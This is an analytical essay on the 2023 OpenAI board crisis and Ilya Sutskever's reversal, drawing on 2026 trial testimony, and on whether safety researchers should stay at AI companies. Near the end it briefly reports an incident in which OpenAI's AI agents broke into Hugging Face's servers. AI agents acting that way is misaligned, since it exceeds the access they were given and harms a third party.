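A less flattering explanation for the reversal is that Sutskever would have lost a fortune if OpenAI had collapsed. He told Musk's lawyer in court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). That made him one of the largest individual shareholders. Reuters reported that the stake had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025. Brockman's stake was worth around $30 billion.

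Those figures are a poor guide to what he stood to lose in 2023. Ortutay and O'Brien gave OpenAI's value at the time of the trial as $852 billion, so $7 billion is roughly 0.8 per cent of the company. In November 2023 OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The same percentage would then have been worth about $700 million. This estimate is crude because it ignores new share issues, any shares he has sold and any he had not yet earned, but the sum was clearly large enough to influence somebody.

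Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever in the deposition whether he had been concerned about losing his equity on the Saturday after the firing. "I was not concerned," Sutskever said. His own lawyer then instructed him not to say what he had thought it was worth. The denial is of limited use because it covers only the Saturday, and he changed sides on the Monday. He may not have been worried on Saturday because he did not yet believe the company would collapse.

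Sutskever's vote to fire Altman is also weak evidence that he cared about more than his shares. Removing a popular chief executive put those shares at risk, but Sutskever did not think so, because he expected the employees to have no strong feelings about the firing.

His response to other offers is better evidence against a purely financial motive. He had turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI. He also opposed the merger with Anthropic, which might have preserved some of OpenAI's value. In court, he explained that he had disliked an earlier proposal for Tesla to absorb OpenAI because, as Lopatto quoted him, "it would kill a dream". He said that people who start a company have dreams for it, and that they give those up when another company absorbs it. He also said that he had felt "a great deal of ownership" of OpenAI and had put his life into it.

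Sutskever had both financial and emotional reasons to save OpenAI that Monday. No testimony can now establish how much each mattered, and he may not know either.

The stake is a more serious problem for his reliability as a witness. He still owned it when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Because of his financial interest, Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness, which would have let them question him more aggressively. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway. He helped OpenAI on the central issue in the lawsuit by testifying that nobody had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit.

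But Sutskever had a financial interest in defending Altman's honesty. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Musk was asking the court to remove Altman. Sutskever could not deny having written the memo, but he could have told the jury that he no longer believed it.

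## What the reversal says about the power of safety-minded insiders

### Safety, profit and honesty

Geoffrey Hinton saw a contest over resources at OpenAI between people who wanted to spend heavily on safety, like Sutskever, and people interested in profits, like Altman. The exit agreements and Leike's complaint about computing power, which emerged after Sutskever's departure, seemed to support this view. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, argued that they appeared to confirm the old board's suspicions. But neither is evidence of why four directors voted to fire Altman in November 2023.

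The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has long held that the firing was mostly about "ordinary business issues", and in November 2025 he took Sutskever's deposition as confirmation. He thinks Altman has a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even compared with his peers, though he would not swap him for a generic replacement. He considers it a brilliant move to blame the firing on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophes, and on other AI safety advocates. He thinks this buried the complaints about Altman's conduct and gave Altman's side a reason to remake the board.

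OpenAI's lawyer was still pursuing this connection in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism. She then established that Holden Karnofsky, whom Sutskever also linked to the funder, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. But the scapegoating could happen without anyone planning it, because the directors had given no examples of Altman's conduct and several of them were known to care about AI risk. Outsiders guessed that this concern was behind the firing.

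WilmerHale's 2024 review mostly supports Mowshowitz. The law firm conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, it found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and that they had not acted because of worries about product safety, security, finances or the pace of development. WilmerHale also concluded that their public statement, which cited a lack of candour, had accurately described their reasons.

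OpenAI released only this summary, on the day its board announced that Altman would rejoin the board. Techzine reported that six people involved in the inquiry thought the inquiry seemed designed to limit transparency. Field reported from the trial that Zilis told the court she was most troubled, in the aftermath, by what she saw as the firm's failure to tell the public what really happened. She is close to Musk and hardly neutral, but the complaint is fair. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement on the review that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

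Toner's trial testimony makes it hard to separate honesty from safety. She said she had not been surprised to learn from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had come to believe that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

OpenAI's directors could not hold the company to its mission without reliable information. At least one of their grievances, over the enhancements to GPT-4, concerned a safety committee's approval. Even if WilmerHale is right that no worry about a particular product led to the firing, the directors could have acted partly to protect their ability to supervise safety. According to Field, Murati texted Altman that weekend that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". This was Murati's paraphrase, but it suggests they were thinking about more than office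 politics.

Mowshowitz is right about the immediate cause. Murati testified that Altman kept delaying decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear after he returned, so the management complaints were not just a pretext for removing him. Hinton's account fits the later quarrel over the Superalignment team better than it fits the firing. But "ordinary business issues" understates how much the directors thought was at stake if they could not trust the person leading the work on AGI to tell them the truth.

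### Whether an explanation would have saved the firing

Mowshowitz also argues that the attempt would have worked if the people behind it had been open about their reasons from the start and otherwise carried it out well. He thinks Murati could have become chief executive. He faults her and Sutskever for refusing to tell employees what had upset them, and says both "lost their nerve and folded".

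Toner also put much of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati failed to see that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". The directors and Murati seem to have been waiting for each other to win over the staff.

Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors worked in secret because Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could fire him if he had any inkling of their plan, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*. Sutskever had also feared leaks. These fears explain the directors' silence before the dismissal, but not why they said so little afterward, since Altman knew by Friday afternoon.

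After that, legal advice may have mattered more. Sutskever called the advice poor, but its content is not public. A cautious lawyer could well have told the directors not to publish an accusation of lying that they might have to prove in court. Altman was also thinking about lawsuits, and wondered in his messages to Murati whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me".

The directors also depended on Murati. The memo contained many of her screenshots, and publishing it would have exposed her as its main source while she was running the company. By Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back, so she might have disputed how they had interpreted her complaints. A public disagreement with her could have been worse for them than saying nothing.

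The directors could still have published two or three examples from their own knowledge, with dates, such as the disputed safety approvals and Altman's ownership of the startup fund, without mentioning Murati. Employees would at least have had something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

It is much less clear whether that would have been enough. Nadella testified that he suspected some "jealousies" behind the firing, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Better evidence might have changed his mind about Altman, but he also wanted to keep OpenAI's researchers away from competitors, and he would have wanted that whether or not Altman had lied.

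California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reported that by Saturday 18 November Satya Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for people leaving OpenAI. The directors therefore had about a day to persuade the staff before an alternative began to take shape. The firing probably failed because the directors stayed silent, though speaking openly might only have divided the staff.

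### Staff, computing power and money

Explaining the firing well would not have removed a weakness in OpenAI's structure. The board had legal control of the company, but the staff could leave for Microsoft, which had money and computers for them. In a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, Nadella had said that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI. Zilis took this to mean complete control and called it "terrifying", because it was not what she and others had fought for.

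In court, Nadella said the remark had been about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI under development if OpenAI had imploded. "We have agency," he said. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) described some of the rights Microsoft had obtained in its deals with OpenAI. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to commercialise the technology, though OpenAI kept the right to do so too. Microsoft also had the right to take part in "major decisions" that affected commercialisation and to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

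Those rights made Microsoft a plausible new employer for the people who built OpenAI's models. This made Altman's dismissal much harder to sustain, although the rights did not let Microsoft stop the board from dismissing him.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale that would have let them cash in some of their shares, and few investors would have paid the planned price during a mass resignation. Many employees doubtless supported Altman for other reasons, and the sale does not show that they were insincere. But their letter was a poor test of whether the accusations against him were true, because they had a financial reason to want the crisis over and had not seen the evidence.

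The sale also makes it harder to say whether the employees would have left. They risked little by signing a letter, but leaving might have destroyed much of the value of their shares, so the best outcome for most of them was to threaten to resign, get Altman back and stay. However, if the directors had refused and the sale had collapsed, employees would have lost one of their main financial reasons to stay, and Microsoft had offered all of them jobs.

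Employees could also leave for competitors. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support, saying it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk. Nadella testified that he also worried about recruiters poaching employees.

The threat to leave was probably credible, though not for all 747 people who had signed by the end of Monday. Losing even a few dozen of the researchers and engineers who trained the models at once would have badly damaged OpenAI. Whether the threat worked depended on how much a director cared about that damage. Sutskever cared a great deal, and by Wednesday the three independent directors had also agreed to Altman's return.

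Microsoft then had a say in who replaced them. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, according to WIRED. The Microsoft group vetoed at least two, and another later joined the board. Nadella described this input as suggestions, but they must have been difficult to ignore, whatever OpenAI's bylaws said, because Microsoft had just offered to hire the entire staff.

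Altman legally needed the directors' votes to return, so they still won some concessions. But they could not keep him out and also keep the company intact.

A later board would face an even larger investor. Nadella said that after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held a bigger stake in the for-profit business than the nonprofit did. According to Courthouse News, the nonprofit and the for-profit now have the same board members, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board.

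### Loyalty to the mission, the company and colleagues

On the Friday of the firing, Sutskever could believe that he was serving both OpenAI's mission and its employees. He thought that Altman made it harder to build AGI safely and that OpenAI would run better without him. He did not expect his colleagues to mind much.

By Monday, Sutskever's reasons for distrusting Altman had not changed, but OpenAI seemed unlikely to survive without Altman. Most of Sutskever's colleagues in the office wanted Altman back, while the independent directors, who had acted partly on Sutskever's evidence, needed him to keep supporting the firing. He sided with the staff and left Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo to defend a firing he had helped initiate.

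It is easy to argue that Sutskever's reversal was a failure of nerve. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. If he believed that an untrustworthy person should not lead the development of AGI, a revolt by employees who liked that person was no reason to change his mind. OpenAI had told investors in writing that the mission came before profit, and Toner was prepared to accept what that implied. A director who enforces such a principle only when it is easy offers little protection. Sutskever also gave up his vote without any publicly known conditions, when he might have used it to demand, for example, that OpenAI publish the full findings of an investigation.

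But Sutskever faced a different choice on Monday than he had on Thursday, when he voted to replace Altman at the head of an intact OpenAI. By Monday, if Altman wasn't reinstated, he would probably lead many of the same researchers at Microsoft, where he could keep working toward AGI with ample computing power and no nonprofit board above him. Someone who distrusted Altman could reasonably have preferred to have him back at OpenAI, where directors would still have some authority over him.

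The best defence of the reversal is that a person who votes on the basis of a prediction should reconsider when it proves wrong. Sutskever has not made this defence in these terms, but he has said that he feared OpenAI would be destroyed and that he cared about it. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, which fits his account.

The defence of Sutskever's reversal is weakened by the possibility that Altman's team might not have survived the move to Microsoft intact, and rebuilding would have taken time. If Sutskever thought Altman was dangerous enough, even a delay might have been worth the loss of OpenAI. Giving in also showed future directors that a popular chief executive could overturn his own dismissal. But Sutskever had little time to weigh any of this, and he was trying to save a company he had helped to build.

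On balance, Sutskever's decision to change his vote was defensible, because by Monday courage alone would not have kept the company running. His worst failures came earlier, when he misjudged the staff and did not check Murati's claims, and over the weekend, when he gave employees no reason to believe that the board had a serious case. Mowshowitz's charge that Sutskever lost his nerve fits that silence better than the change of vote.

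### Staying or leaving in 2026

Sutskever's experience bears on whether safety researchers should work inside AI companies whose plans worry them. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged them to leave. He wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He recalled once playing down the risks himself so that he could keep doing research he loved.

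Bengio has an interest in the matter because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to hire such people. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. He also conceded that there are "real reasons to continue" at a company, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has.

Some people have tried to keep part of that access while gaining independence. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he was moving to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. He argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If he is right, replacing a chief executive, as Sutskever attempted, would not solve the problem, even if the new one meant well.

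Public comments by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment when Sutskever's deposition became public, suggest that he stayed because he saw the company and its leader differently. In remarks that Mowshowitz quoted, he accepted that there was plenty to criticise but predicted that history would find Altman "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". He had also spoken out shortly before about OpenAI's legal tactics. Someone who believes the leadership is basically decent and will tolerate criticism has good reason to stay and argue over particular decisions, with access that an outsider lacks.

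People with a much darker view also stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race between AI companies. In an interview that Bengio quoted, Coxon said many who remained had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. He called this near-resignation, but it is also a reason to stay, because if a company will build the system anyway, losing its most careful researcher may make the system worse.

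Insiders can also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key employees still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. In November 2023, by contrast, Sutskever and Murati did not tell their colleagues what they had told the directors.

A month later, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed how exposed an employee can be. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and of violating policies on sensitive information. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which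 its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave few details. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss them.

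Sutskever's position in 2023 only partly resembled that of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. As an employee, he depended on Altman. As a director, he owed his legal duty to the nonprofit, could discuss Altman in confidence with other directors and could vote on whether to dismiss him. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had no such vote. Their case is a better guide than his to what an employee can expect from challenging management.

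The employees of 2023 nevertheless proved stronger than the directors, because almost all of them threatened to leave at once and had somewhere to go. They are the only group known to have forced OpenAI's board to back down, and they did so to bring Altman back. When Sutskever and Leike left in 2024 without a similar mass threat, OpenAI disbanded their team within days. This is a problem for Bengio's appeal if he hopes departures will pressure the companies. Researchers who leave one at a time may do valuable work elsewhere, but they are easier to replace than a large group that leaves together.
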